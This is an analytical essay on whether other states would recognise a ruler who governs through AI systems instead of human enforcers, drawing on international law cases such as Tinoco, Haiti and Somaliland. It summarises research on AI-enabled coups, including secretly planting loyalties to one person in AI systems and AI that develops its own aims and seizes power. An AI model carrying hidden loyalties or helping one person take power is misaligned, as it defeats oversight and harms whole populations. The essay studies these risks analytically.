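# International recognition and sovereignty for a state ruled by one person through AI

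## What do recognition and sovereignty mean, and what kind of ruler is in question?

In international law, recognition is one state's acceptance that a territory and its people form a state, or that a particular authority speaks and acts for an existing state. People use "sovereignty" more loosely, to mean a ruler's control of his own country, his freedom from foreign interference or his standing among other rulers. These usually go together, but the distinction matters for a ruler who holds his country by force alone. He can make the people inside its borders obey, while a seat at the United Nations, a treaty or a bank account abroad depends on outsiders whom his police cannot reach.

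Many governments have operated with that gap. A solo ruler here means one person who holds supreme power in a state and enforces it mainly through AI systems instead of human soldiers, police and officials. He would need far fewer people at home than any ruler before him. Would other states accept that he had the right to act for the country (his *external legitimacy*, as distinct from acceptance by the people he rules), and what would he lose if they refused? No such state exists, so the evidence has to come from governments staffed by people, and some of it will apply to a solo ruler better than the rest.

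### Recognising a state and recognising a government

Somaliland, a region that proclaimed its independence from Somalia in 1991, has its own flag and passport. On 26 December 2025 Israel became the first country to recognise it, as Majumdar reported in *Israel becomes first nation to recognize Somaliland* (2025). Israel was deciding whether a separate state exists on that territory. Somalia and the African Union objected sharply, and Egypt, Turkey and Djibouti condemned the move, according to *Israel officially recognizes Somaliland* (2025) by the German broadcaster DW.

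On 3 July 2025, Russia became the first country to recognise the Taliban, the Islamist movement that took Kabul in August 2021, as the government of Afghanistan. Afghanistan's existence as a state was never in doubt, but other governments had not accepted the people running it. Dawn's *Russia first country to recognise Afghan Taliban* (2025) recounts that the Russian foreign ministry issued its statement after accepting credentials (the documents that name a state's representatives) from Kabul's new ambassador.

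Just Security's *Between Legitimacy and Control* (2021), a legal analysis of the Taliban takeover, explains that who counts as the government determines whose envoys are diplomats, who can consent to treaties for the state, who has a head of state's immunity and who can access the state's assets abroad. Many governments used to announce their decisions to recognise new governments. Towards the end of the twentieth century, many stopped because an announcement looked like approval of how the new rulers had come to power. Outsiders now often have to infer recognition from conduct. Accepting an ambassador implies recognition, since only a government can appoint one, but talking to an armed group to evacuate citizens or deliver aid does not.

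The lack of an embassy also need not mean that one side denies the other is a government. Just Security gives the example of the United States and Iran, which went decades without diplomatic relations. Non-recognition, in the strict sense, is a refusal to treat an authority as a government or a territory as a state. Sanctions, meaning deliberate restrictions on trade, finance or travel, can fall on a government whose status no one disputes. A solo ruler could therefore be isolated without being unrecognised, or the reverse.

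### When is a territory a state?

The usual starting point is the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), a treaty among American governments. Under Article 1, a state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. By May 2016 only sixteen countries, all in the Americas, had ratified the treaty, but its definition has spread well beyond them. The American Society of International Law's entry on the treaty describes it as the generally accepted standard. Vijai Kumar's *Challenges Facing the Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (2024) criticizes the four criteria as rigid and contrasts them with state practice and the right of self-determination. That right belongs to peoples, so a founder with territory and weapons but no popular backing would struggle to invoke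 it.

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a territory that meets all four criteria is a state if other states refuse to recognise it. On the declaratory view, it is already a state, and recognition only acknowledges the fact. The convention takes this view. Article 3 makes a state's political existence independent of recognition and gives it the right, even before anyone recognises it, to defend itself, pass laws and set up courts. On the constitutive view, the territory becomes a state only through recognition.

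Somaliland shows how the two theories differ. Suppose it has met the criteria since 1991. A declaratory theorist would say that it had been a state for 34 years before Israel recognized it. A constitutive theorist would say that it became one on 26 December 2025, and then perhaps only in relation to Israel. The main difficulty with the constitutive view is that the same territory can be a state to some countries and not to others, and no rule sets how many must recognize it. The declaratory view has difficulty with the fourth criterion, the capacity to enter into relations with other states, because relations require a willing partner. Its defenders can answer that *capacity* means being able to deal with other states without a superior's permission, whether or not any of them want to. That seems the right reading of the text, but it means that an entity could meet the criterion without having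 relations with any state.

The dispute probably matters less to a solo ruler than its prominence in textbooks suggests. If the declaratory view is correct, a territory that he has made into a state has legal protections before any government recognizes it, and under Article 4 a state's rights do not depend on its power to enforce them. Those protections are useful, but they do not oblige anyone to sign a treaty with him or lend him money.

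Recognition of a government raises a similar dispute. Just Security argues that recognition does not create governmental status, which traditionally depends on effective control, meaning actual power over a state's territory and administration. One large practical difference is that recognition of a state is irrevocable under Article 6 of the convention, whereas outsiders can and do change which government they recognise. In 2011 France recognised the rebel National Transitional Council as the government of Libya while Muammar Gaddafi still held part of the country, but Libya remained a state throughout.

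### What force at home can secure

"Sovereignty" also has several meanings. In *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001) distinguishes four. *Interdependence sovereignty* is a state's ability to control the movement of goods, capital, people, ideas and disease across its borders. *Domestic sovereignty* is the structure of authority inside the state and how effectively it regulates behaviour. *Vattelian sovereignty*, named after the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is the exclusion of outside authority. *International legal sovereignty* is mutual recognition, by which states treat one another as competent to make agreements, typically treaties.

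Force helps a ruler most with domestic sovereignty. Even here, Krasner distinguishes people's acceptance of an authority from the control that officials exercise, and machines that watch and punish people would supply only the control. A ruler who needs nobody's cooperation might not need the acceptance. Interdependence sovereignty also depends largely on control. A solo ruler could close a border or monitor a network more thoroughly than a human border service does, but he could not force foreigners to invest.

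Vattelian sovereignty depends on whose force is greater. Krasner describes four ways in which rulers lose autonomy. They may sign conventions that open their domestic conduct to outside scrutiny, or contract away some of their autonomy in return for something. Stronger states may also coerce them with threats, or impose terms on a country too weak to resist. A small state with perfect internal order could still have terms imposed on it. Force at home cannot secure international legal sovereignty, because that consists of decisions other governments make. A ruler might try to frighten them into those decisions, but that takes force abroad, which is different from force at home and more expensive.

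Krasner calls sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together". In his examples, Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) kept its international legal sovereignty in the 1990s without effective control at home, and the eastern European states of the Cold War had recognition while the Soviet Union penetrated their domestic institutions. A solo ruler could have the reverse problem, with firm control at home but no recognition from other states. Afghanistan between August 2021 and July 2025 comes fairly close to that. The Taliban's position towards the outside world is comparable to such a ruler's, but their position at home is much less so, since they are a movement with many thousands of human members.

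Krasner also describes recognition as a bargaining instrument. Members of the European Union were able to trade away some of their autonomy because they had the standing to make treaties, and a ruler without that standing cannot make that kind of trade. Krasner uses the term "organised hypocrisy" for the way governments endorse conflicting principles, such as non-intervention and human rights, and then mostly act on interest. A solo ruler's prospects may therefore be better or worse than the legal rules suggest.

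### The premise of a ruler without followers

The idea that one person might control a country without human supporters comes from research on AI and coups, particularly *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research institute that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Its premise is that even dictators have always depended on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Sufficiently capable AI might remove that dependence.

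In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote the report, gives an example of rulers' old dependence on other people's cooperation. Officers in Ghana seized power, but so much of society was dissatisfied that the country would not function for them, and they ended up handing over to a more democratic government. Davidson suggests that with capable enough AI, they might have replaced the people who would not cooperate.

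Forethought describes three routes to such a position. Developers could build an AI workforce that openly follows one leader's orders above all else. Someone could secretly make AI systems loyal to one person while they appear to serve the state. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to the strongest AI capabilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. These routes can be combined. For example, a company head could order an obedient AI workforce to plant hidden loyalties in systems that the army later buys.

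All of this rests on strong assumptions about capability. The report concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, together with robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. According to the report, this would require systems much more advanced than those of April 2025. It also describes broad disagreement about whether and when such systems will arrive, though many researchers and industry leaders consider five to ten years plausible. Some of its figures are conditional projections. For instance, companies could run millions or billions of AI workers by 2030 if AI by then matched the human brain in computational efficiency. AI has advanced since the report came out, but people still staff the armies, police forces and ministries of every government.

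The premise seems more plausible for taking power than for keeping it. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so a plotter would not need to automate a whole army. Running a country for years with no willing soldiers, clerks or engineers would be much harder, and a real solo ruler might well keep some human staff for a long time. He would also have to keep control of his own AI systems. Forethought's report allows for coups in which the AI turns out to have its own aims and later takes power from the person who used it.

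The question of recognition matters only if some other states can still refuse the ruler, and in an extreme case none could. Forethought considers it possible that very rapid AI progress would let whoever seized the leading AI country (in its view the United States at present, perhaps China later) go on to control the rest of the world.

If they can, a solo ruler may face a problem abroad that coup plotters face at home. Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side, so the plotter's main task is to make each of them expect the others to go along. An army of machines would remove much of that problem, but foreign governments also watch one another. After Russia recognised the Taliban, the conflict researcher Conrad Schetter told DW that if more countries followed, Qatar among them, Western states would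 come under considerable political pressure to do the same. The analogy is loose, since a government that guesses wrong about recognition risks less than a soldier who backs the losing side, but it suggests that a solo ruler would still need to do some persuading abroad.

### Three ways of becoming a solo ruler

How much persuading other states need depends on how the ruler came to rule through AI. In the *incumbent case* he was already the recognised head of the government and then replaced its human enforcers with AI. This resembles what Davidson calls an executive coup, in which a sitting leader removes the checks on his power one at a time. Davidson's example is Venezuela, where it is hard to say which day the old order ended. The ruler's ambassadors are already in post and his signature is on file, and without a clear break, no single event forces other states to reconsider recognising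 him.

In the *seizure case*, the ruler overthrew the recognised government of an existing state. He might be a general or a private citizen. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of an AI company manufactures an army of small drones and declares himself acting head of state. The state still exists, but other governments have to decide who acts for it, and the people he ousted may be in foreign capitals asking for support.

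In the *new-state case*, he claims a territory as a new state. Forethought's scenarios all take place inside existing countries, so this case extends the premise. It is also the hardest of the three, because the ruler has to win acceptance for the territory as well as for himself, usually over the objections of the state he is leaving. Somaliland waited 34 years for its first recognition, even though its population wanted it.

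The size of the state matters in each of these cases. Other governments could hardly stop dealing with an incumbent who ran a great power, but they could press a small state's incumbent without much harm to themselves. After a seizure in a great power, many would probably find ways to do business with the winner, whatever they called him, while after one in a small state, the neighbours might back the people he had thrown out. A breakaway territory that took a large share of a great power's arsenal could bargain, but a small enclave would need a patron. The record offers limited help in checking these expectations, because Forethought worries most about the country at the frontier of AI development, where other governments' refusal would have the least effect, while Afghanistan and Somaliland are poor, weak and far from that frontier.

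## Does control by force make a ruler the government in law?

For most of the twentieth century, lawyers and foreign ministries generally held that a group that had overthrown the old government and now ran the country was its government in law, however it had come to power. Since the early 1990s states have made exceptions, usually in favour of elected presidents whom soldiers had driven out, and lawyers still disagree about what rule, if any, those exceptions follow. The disagreement matters a great deal in the seizure case, where a solo ruler has taken power from a recognised government, and less in the incumbent case, where he already held power.

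### What effective control requires

Pavlopoulos explains in *The International Legal Criteria for Governmental Status* (2024) that a newcomer who faces a rival needs effective control over a substantial majority of the state's territory and population. Control of the capital alone, or control that may last only weeks, is unlikely to be enough. An established government needs much less control and can keep its status after losing most of the country. During the Spanish Civil War, most states kept recognising the republic while Franco's forces held most of Spain's territory and population, and recognised Franco only once he had effective control of the country.

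A new government must also be autonomous, which rules out one that takes orders from another state. Lawyers normally presume that a government is autonomous, but they presume it is not if it came to power unconstitutionally under foreign occupation or through an unlawful foreign invasion. Vietnam's army installed the Heng Samrin government in Cambodia in 1979, and most states refused to treat it as Cambodia's government, apparently because it could not have survived without Vietnamese troops. The Ugandan government that followed Tanzania's army into power the same year could survive on its own, and other states generally accepted it. Foreign influence alone does not make a government a puppet, so a solo ruler who bought his AI systems abroad would probably pass, but one whose supplier's government could dictate his decisions in every area might not.

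British ministers used to say that, to be recognised, a new regime needed the obedience of most of the population, control of most of the country and a reasonable prospect of permanence. In 1980 Britain stopped announcing its recognition of governments, but it would still decide how to deal with a new regime partly by whether the regime could effectively control the territory by itself and seemed likely to go on doing so. The new wording no longer mentioned obedience, though it is hard to see how anyone could control a country whose people did not obey.

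On the usual reading, obedience counts even if people obey out of fear. Pavlopoulos treats habitual obedience as evidence that control will last, and holds that popular approval is unnecessary. Widespread opposition hurts a claimant because it casts doubt on whether he can stay in power, which Pavlopoulos suggests may partly explain why few states have accepted the Taliban or Myanmar's military. On this view, obedience secured by fear counts as much as obedience from loyalty, and a ruler whose surveillance made resistance hopeless could show better prospects of lasting control than most juntas.

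In *Whither Democratic Legitimism?* (2015), the American lawyer Brad Roth treats popular acquiescence as a stand-in for popular will. Outsiders presumed that people who put up with a regime had in some sense accepted it, since the alternative was to let foreign powers decide, and people were likely to see those powers as predators. As a result, he writes, "political communities have the right to be ruled by their own thugs". But on his account the presumption can fail when governments of very different political outlooks all conclude that the population has clearly rejected the regime.

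Critics of a solo ruler can argue that silence under total surveillance is poor evidence that people have accepted him. But repudiation has to be visible, as in an election result or a country-wide revolt, and a ruler with machines everywhere could prevent both. So even on Roth's account, coerced obedience probably counts as acceptance by default. The more complete the coercion, the harder that default is to overturn, because outsiders have less evidence of repudiation.

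### Refusing coup governments, or saying nothing about them

Latin America had many coups, and its diplomats produced two opposite policies on recognising the governments that resulted. One came from Carlos Tobar of Ecuador, who proposed in 1907 that states should refuse to recognise governments that came to power unconstitutionally. In December of that year the five Central American republics wrote a version of the Tobar doctrine into a treaty, promising not to recognise any government that took power by a coup or revolution against a recognised government until freely elected representatives had reorganised the country in constitutional form.

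In 1930 Mexico's foreign secretary, Genaro Estrada, announced that his country would stop granting recognition to governments, because doing so implied a judgment on other countries' internal affairs. Under the Estrada doctrine, Mexico could keep or withdraw its diplomats, but it would not judge anyone's right to govern. Most governments now follow a similar policy, which amounts to accepting whoever is in control when nobody disputes that control.

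Under this policy a state stops announcing which governments it recognises, but after a coup its foreign ministry must still decide whom to deal with as the government. In contested cases, states often announce their decision anyway. Britain recognised Juan Guaidó as interim president of Venezuela in 2019, nearly forty years after saying it would stop making such statements, and Canada said in 2021 that it would not recognise the Taliban. Roth goes further, arguing that states have no discretion to ignore the question, because they must take a position whenever a legal issue depends on who the government is.

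Britain stopped announcing in 1980 which governments it recognised, so the English High Court later had to decide for itself who governed Somalia. It considered whether the claimant was the constitutional government, how much administrative control it had and how stable that control was, what dealings the British government had with it and, in marginal cases, how widely other states recognised it. A ruler whom no state has formally refused to recognise may therefore lack standing in a foreign court simply because that country's government has not dealt with him as a government.

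The 1907 treaty left rulers who seized power a way to gain recognition, even though the Tobar doctrine seems much harsher on them than the Estrada doctrine. They could hold an election, and the treaty had few provisions for checking that it was free, a gap that was soon tested in Costa Rica.

### The Tinoco arbitration

In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, used the army to overthrow President Alfredo González, who fled to the United States. Tinoco called an election and received about 61,000 votes to another candidate's 259. He adopted a new constitution in June and ruled until August 1919, when he resigned and left for Europe. His government fell the next month. In 1920 the restored government passed a Law of Nullities, which cancelled a currency issue Tinoco had authorised and the contracts his executive had made with private parties. Two British companies suffered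 losses as a result: the Royal Bank of Canada, which held 998,000 colones in Tinoco's banknotes, and an oil company with a concession to explore.

Britain took up their claims, and the two governments agreed on a single arbitrator, William Howard Taft, the Chief Justice of the United States. His decision is in the United Nations' *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923). Britain had to argue that Tinoco had been the government of Costa Rica, even though it had refused to recognise him.

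Costa Rica pointed out that many leading powers had also withheld recognition from Tinoco's government. Twenty governments had recognised it, among them Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Spain and the Vatican. The United States had refused because Tinoco had taken power illegally, and Britain, France and Italy had followed its lead. Costa Rica could not sign the Treaty of Versailles, although Tinoco had declared war on Germany. Taft accepted that non-recognition is usually good evidence that a regime lacks independence and control, but he reasoned that it carries less weight when states have judged how the regime began without examining whether it governed. He therefore gave less weight to Washington's disapproval than to the evidence that Tinoco's courts had sat, his congress had legislated and no rival government had operated on Costa Rican soil for more than two years.

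Costa Rica also argued that a regime set up in breach of the constitution of 1871 could not be a government. Taft replied that no revolution could then create a new government, since any revolution sets the old constitution aside. The 1907 treaty did not help Costa Rica either, because a treaty among five states could not change the general rule or bind a country that had not signed it. By Taft's account, every signatory except Nicaragua had also accepted Tinoco's election as sufficient and recognised him.

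A third objection was that Britain could not rely on Tinoco's acts after refusing to recognize his government. Taft saw nothing unfair in Britain doing so, because Costa Rica's restored government had not changed its position in reliance on the refusal. If anything, the refusal had helped the restored government into power. Taft concluded that Tinoco's government had been an actual sovereign government and that its valid obligations passed to its successor.

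Britain had won the argument, but it lost both claims. Taft still had to decide whether each claim would have been valid against Tinoco's own government. The oil concession failed under Tinoco's own law because his 1917 constitution required both chambers to approve the tax exemptions it contained, and only one had.

The bank's claim depended on where the money had gone. In July 1919, when Tinoco's support was collapsing and martial law was in force, his treasury deposited a million colones in irregular notes at the Royal Bank. The finance minister asked the bank to keep the notes out of circulation and promised to replace them by 15 September, with 10 per cent interest on whatever the government used. The government then drew on the account and, according to the accounts in the United Nations text, wrote two cheques for $100,000 each on 2 August. One covered the head of state's expenses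 on his "approaching trip abroad". The other paid Tinoco's brother, José Joaquín, four years' salary and office expenses for a legation in Italy. Tinoco left the country that month.

Taft held that the bank had to show that it had supplied money in good faith for the government's legitimate use. It could not, because it knew that the departing president was taking the money to live on in exile. Costa Rica therefore did not owe the money. According to the digest in Probe International's *Odious Debts* (1988), the bank did receive a mortgage connected with the brother's $100,000, because Costa Rica had disowned the payment and so had no just claim to the security.

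The Tinoco award is the clearest authority for the view that force can make a government in law. It also shows the risk of dealing with such a government, because the state answers for what the ruler does as its government but not for what he takes for himself. In Costa Rica, a cheque to the president's brother was easy enough to identify as private. Private spending would be harder to identify in a state where one man decided everything and nobody else kept the books. A careful lender would therefore want proof of what the money was for before lending, which might offend the ruler and cost him money.

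Tinoco's regime was also gentler than the one considered here. Even the committee that later called for his indictment admitted that the country had applauded his election, and Taft relied heavily on the people's acquiescence. Taft never had to decide a case in which the population had obeyed only out of fear from the start.

### Has democracy become a condition?

In 1992 the American lawyer Thomas Franck argued that the old rule was dying out. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Recognition of States and Governments* (1999) summarises his view that a right to democratic governance was emerging in international law, and that other states' acceptance of a government increasingly depended on whether it ruled with its people's consent. If he was right, a solo ruler who held no real elections would have trouble getting other states to accept his government, however firmly he controlled the country.

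Erika de Wet examined the record more than twenty years later, mainly in Africa, and denied that any such rule had formed. States create a customary rule when they act consistently because they believe the law requires it, and she found that they had accepted too many coups. Six lawyers replied, and *Introduction to the AJIL Unbound Symposium on Recognition of Governments* (Gathii, 2015) sets out their positions. Jure Vidmar agreed that effective control still comes first, but thought that human rights could be decisive when neither side controls the whole territory. Jean d'Aspremont, who in 2006 had described democracy as the test of legitimacy for new governments, now accepted de Wet's reading of the evidence.

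Christina Cerna made the most direct challenge, arguing that nobody needs to search for a customary rule because states in the Americas, Europe and Africa have bound themselves by treaty to defend democracy. Vasiliki Saranti made the narrower claim that a regional customary rule was forming in the Americas, and Obiora Okafor asked whether the right of self-determination in the two main human rights covenants might support a similar rule worldwide. Taft's answer to the 1907 treaty also applies to Cerna's argument. Such treaties can oblige their members to shun a coup government, but they cannot settle its status for everyone else. They could still cause serious difficulties for a solo ruler in the Americas, though a ruler in a region without such treaties could ignore them.

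Pavlopoulos has since offered a different explanation that fits more of the same events. He argues that states have come to prefer whoever has the better claim under the country's existing constitution, rather than whoever is more democratic. A constitutional claimant now keeps or even gains his status as the government while someone else controls the entire country, and effective control decides only when no such claimant exists. This would explain why states stood by the elected presidents of Haiti and Honduras but accepted the rulers who emerged from the coups in The Gambia in 1994, Egypt in 2013 and Sudan in 2019.

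There are reasons to be cautious about Pavlopoulos's theory. He presumes that states are free to choose their own political systems, and where state practice allows two readings, he takes the one that preserves that freedom. This is a defensible legal method, but it means that the theory partly determines the choice of evidence. Roth regards loyalty to constitutions as such as a formula for "locking in established elites". Egypt also does not fit the theory easily, since the president whom the army removed in 2013 was both elected and constitutional. It fits only if one says that he had dropped his claim or could no longer press it.

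### Haiti, 1991 to 1994

Writers on this question all have to explain the case of Haiti. Haitians elected Jean-Bertrand Aristide president by a large majority in December 1990, with international observers watching. Army officers overthrew him in September 1991 and soon had complete control of the country, which made them its government under the old test of effective control.

Other states declined normal diplomatic relations with the officers and continued to treat the exiled Aristide as president. In October 1991 the United Nations General Assembly demanded his restoration, and in 1993 the Security Council imposed mandatory sanctions. The officers were still in power in July 1994, when the Council authorised a multinational force to remove them. They agreed to go that September, when American troops were already on their way, and Aristide returned in October to finish his term.

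Franck could point to Haiti, where a junta had total control but no recognition. The effective-control test cannot explain this without an exception, but the case does not show what the exception is. Aristide had won a free election, he was president under the constitution, and the officers had been repudiated about as plainly as a regime can be, so the theories of Franck, Roth and Pavlopoulos all predict the same result. De Wet can accept it too, as one striking case that did not become a rule.

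Cases that have only some of the three features are more useful. In Côte d'Ivoire in 2010, Laurent Gbagbo lost an election to Alassane Ouattara by 46 per cent to 54 and refused to leave office. Outside governments recognised Ouattara. Roth admits that a country so evenly divided had not manifestly repudiated anyone, and relies instead on an earlier peace agreement, particular to this case, in which the parties had accepted international certification of the vote. In Honduras in 2009, the legislature and the courts backed the removal of President Manuel Zelaya, soldiers flew him out of the country, and parliament accepted a resignation letter of disputed authenticity. The UN General Assembly still called on states to recognise no government but his. That result fits Pavlopoulos's theory only if Zelaya had the better constitutional claim, and Pavlopoulos concedes that the text of the constitution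 did not make this clear.

On balance, de Wet seems right that there is no general requirement of democracy. Dozens of governments that have never faced a free election sit in international bodies without challenge. But states do seem to have become reluctant to stop recognizing an elected president who still claims the office, at least when the country is small and the new rulers have few allies. Haiti is also a poor guide to cases where the ruler has the stronger army. Other states refused to recognize the officers for three years without dislodging them, and the officers left when a far stronger army was on its way. Other states might not be able to make that threat against a solo ruler with a capable automated army.

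### The African Union and the way back

The African Union applies the Tobar idea more routinely than most organisations. Its founding treaty bars governments that come to power unconstitutionally from taking part in its activities, and its Peace and Security Council normally suspends a country within days of a coup. It suspended Madagascar in October 2025, after an army unit joined street protests and the unit's commander took power. It suspended Guinea-Bissau the next month, after officers halted the announcement of a presidential election result.

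The African Union has been less strict about readmission. General Brice Oligui Nguema overthrew the president of Gabon in August 2023, and the Union suspended the country the next day. He then oversaw a new constitution, ran for president in April 2025 and won more than 90 per cent of the vote. The Union lifted the suspension later that month, although a charter it adopted in 2007 bars people who carry out a coup from standing in the election that restores constitutional order.

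Tinoco had taken much the same route in 1917, when he seized power, introduced a new constitution and won a lopsided election. Suspension from a regional body is also milder than non-recognition, because it shuts a government out of meetings without denying that it is the government, and other states can still deal with it. The African record suggests that outsiders want some procedure that lets them treat a coup as finished, and that they may not look closely at who is allowed to win. A solo ruler would still have to hold an election, but he could control the count.

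### What the rules mean for an incumbent and for a seizer

An incumbent ruler starts with a strong advantage. If control through machines counts as control, these rules do not oblige other states to reconsider his status when he replaces his police and soldiers. The nearest precedent is probably Peru. In April 1992 President Alberto Fujimori moved to dissolve Congress, in breach of the constitution. Congress impeached him and chose another head of state, as the constitution allowed, but other countries continued to recognise Fujimori. Only months earlier, they had refused to recognise Haiti's officers. Pavlopoulos attributes the contrast to unsettled practice in those years. That may be the full explanation, but the contrast is also what one would expect if foreign governments are reluctant to change whom they recognise.

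An incumbent's main risk of losing recognition comes from an election. Gbagbo and Yahya Jammeh of The Gambia, who lost the vote in 2016, were both sitting presidents who still controlled their countries when other states recognised the winner. Those states did so because the winner had a better constitutional claim. In Venezuela, states split over whom to recognise after the opposition rejected the 2018 election and Guaidó claimed the presidency under the constitution. Maduro kept control, and in January 2023 the opposition's own assembly dissolved Guaidó's interim government. A solo ruler who allowed no contested election would give no rival such a constitutional claim. He would be breaking promises about democracy, perhaps including treaties, but would probably keep his status as the government.

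The legal position of a ruler who seizes power depends heavily on what happens to the person he removed. If Taft's test still applied without exceptions, the new ruler would need only to govern for a while without a rival inside the country. But an ousted president who escapes can, if Pavlopoulos is right, deny him legal status for as long as the president keeps claiming the office, even from abroad. On that view, González might have denied Tinoco that status by continuing to claim the presidency from the United States.

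The seizer would therefore want a resignation. The law is unsettled on whether a resignation signed under duress is valid. Aristide resigned a second time in 2004, and Robert Mugabe resigned in Zimbabwe in 2017 with the army in the streets. Both had at least an arguable case that they were forced, but neither tried to reclaim office, so nobody had to decide whether the resignations were valid. Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi of Yemen retracted his resignation in 2015, and almost every state went on treating him as president until he handed over his powers in 2022.

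He would also want the surviving institutions to appoint him. In July 1940, under German occupation, the French parliament voted full powers to Philippe Pétain, and many states accepted his government for a time. Pavlopoulos infers from cases like this that even a barely plausible constitutional claim may be accepted if it is the only one and the state's central organs do not contest it. A ruler who can constantly watch every legislator and judge could keep them from contesting it. Myanmar's generals made a similar claim in 2021 by invoking the emergency provisions of their own constitution, but many elected legislators were free to object, and several states called the takeover unconstitutional. The generals also lacked control of much of the country, a problem that a solo ruler with a working automated army presumably would not have.

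## Does it matter in law that the government is one person and machines?

No court has had to decide whether a government staffed by machines counts as one. Lawyers developed the effective-control test for rulers who had soldiers, police and clerks, so nobody had reason to ask whether the test required them. An opponent of a solo ruler might object that one person is not a government, that machines cannot control a country for him, that a government must consist of people, or that his rule denies the population its right of self-determination. The law on one-person rule is fairly settled, but the other objections depend much more on inference from rules written for other purposes.

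### Rule by one person

Several states with undisputed governments give one person supreme authority. In Vatican City, the pope holds full legislative, executive and judicial power. The Holy See, the papal government through which he deals with other countries, has diplomatic relations with more than 180 states. In Brunei, Sultan Hassanal Bolkiah rules under emergency powers that date from 1962. He has also been prime minister since 1984, when the country became independent and joined the United Nations. Under Brunei's constitution, he can do no wrong in either his personal or official capacity.

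Eswatini, then called Swaziland, comes closest to the incumbent case. In 1973 King Sobhuza II repealed the constitution, banned political parties and took all legislative, executive and judicial power. Other states continued to recognise his government. His son, Mswati III, now rules under a later constitution that vests executive authority in the king.

Legal writing also allows for a government of one person. Pavlopoulos describes a government as "a person or collectivity of persons" that claims to govern the state. That person may not even need an office. Muammar Gaddafi apparently held none under Libyan law in 2011, and said he had none to resign from. Pavlopoulos thinks Gaddafi kept his claim to be the government by commanding the armed forces, but suggests that his lack of an office may partly explain why states accepted the rebel council while he was still alive. A solo ruler would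 therefore be wise to hold a formal office.

These precedents show only that a state can be recognized when authority is concentrated in one person. All three rulers have human staff, and Mswati relied on soldiers and police to put down protests in 2021. The Holy See is also a special case, because it kept exchanging envoys with other states between 1870 and 1929, when it governed no territory. Its standing comes from a religious office that other governments have dealt with for centuries, and a general whose power rested on making drones could not claim that kind of standing.

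### Control without human enforcers

The closest law on control without soldiers is the law of military occupation. An occupying state owes duties to the people in the territory, so it has a reason to deny that it is the occupier. Courts have therefore had to decide whether a state can still control territory after its troops have left.

Under Article 42 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, territory is occupied when it is actually under the authority of a hostile army. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Occupation Law* (2017) quotes a widespread expert view that this requires "boots on the ground", so a naval or air blockade is not enough. One contributor accepted that this requirement causes problems but found it hard to say which other forms of control should count.

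Jaber and Bantekas (2023) show that courts had already loosened the requirement. After the Second World War, a military tribunal at Nuremberg held that Germany had remained the occupier of Greece and Yugoslavia even where partisans temporarily held ground, because German forces could retake any part of either country at any time. Israel's Supreme Court similarly held that the capacity to dominate an area at any time was sufficient in southern Lebanon. But in 2008 it held that Israel no longer had effective control of Gaza, from which Israel had withdrawn its troops and settlers in 2005.

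The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* (2024) also dealt with Gaza after the withdrawal. The Court said that a state becomes an occupier only once it has placed foreign territory under its effective control. It may then be able to maintain that control without troops on the ground. The Court called their presence "not indispensable", provided that the state can enforce its authority, "including by making its physical presence felt within a reasonable time". The decisive criterion is whether the state has established its authority and can exercise it.

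The Court found that Israel had continued to exercise key elements of authority over Gaza. Israel controlled the land, sea and air borders, restricted the movement of people and goods, collected import and export taxes, and held a buffer zone by military force. The Court concluded that the withdrawal had not entirely released Israel from its obligations as an occupier, and that those obligations had remained in proportion to its control.

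The Court was considering only control that an army had already established, and it did not say that a state could establish control without one. A presence that a state can make felt within a reasonable time also suggests that the state has forces in reserve. The Court quoted a UN inquiry that mentioned constant surveillance flights by remotely piloted aircraft, but it did not decide whether machines alone could enforce a state's authority. Advisory opinions are not binding, though courts and governments give them considerable weight.

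Robert Kolb, in the Lieber Institute's *Of Evolving Belligerent Occupation Law* (2026), argues that the Court has in effect created two kinds of occupation. The first follows the Hague Regulations, requires troops in the territory, and brings all of an occupier's duties. The second, based on the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, applies to particular activities that a foreign power controls, such as the passage of aid across a border, and brings only the duties connected with those activities. Kolb holds that an occupier cannot keep public order or provide for civilian life from a distance.

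The analogy between an occupier and a solo ruler has limits. *The Notion of an Illegal Occupation in the ICJ's Palestine Advisory Opinion* defines occupation as one state's continued presence, without consent, in territory where it is not the rightful sovereign, so a ruler who controls his own country is not an occupier. Courts have also relaxed the test for occupation to protect people, so that a state cannot escape its duties by moving its soldiers across a border. A judge might reasonably find that a distant power has enough control over people to owe them medicine but not enough to sign treaties for them.

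Different parties can also control different activities in the same territory. Hamas ran Gaza's internal administration while Israel controlled its borders. If a solo ruler controlled a country's airspace, ports and payment systems but rebels governed its towns, the 2024 opinion would not help him much, because he would still fall short of effective control.

A solo ruler's case is easier than Gaza's in one respect, though, because his machines would be inside the country. A robot patrol on every street resembles a garrison much more than an air force across the border does, and local machines might do the policing and record-keeping that Kolb thinks an absent army cannot.

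There is some support for treating such machines as the equivalent of people in uniform. Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC's GC IV 2025 Commentary* reviews new guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on the Fourth Geneva Convention. Under the guidance, an uncrewed aircraft counts as an aircraft for medical transport, and there is no reason to deny autonomous ambulances in a convoy the protection that crewed ones receive. A police force is very different from an ambulance, but the ICRC's lawyers judged the vehicle by what it did and treated its lack of a driver as irrelevant.

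Control through machines inside the country would probably count as effective control if it worked. A ruler whose machines kept order, collected taxes and left no rival authority in place would have what foreign ministries usually look for. A government that wanted to refuse recognition could still argue that the test has always meant administration by humans, and no decided case would prove it wrong.

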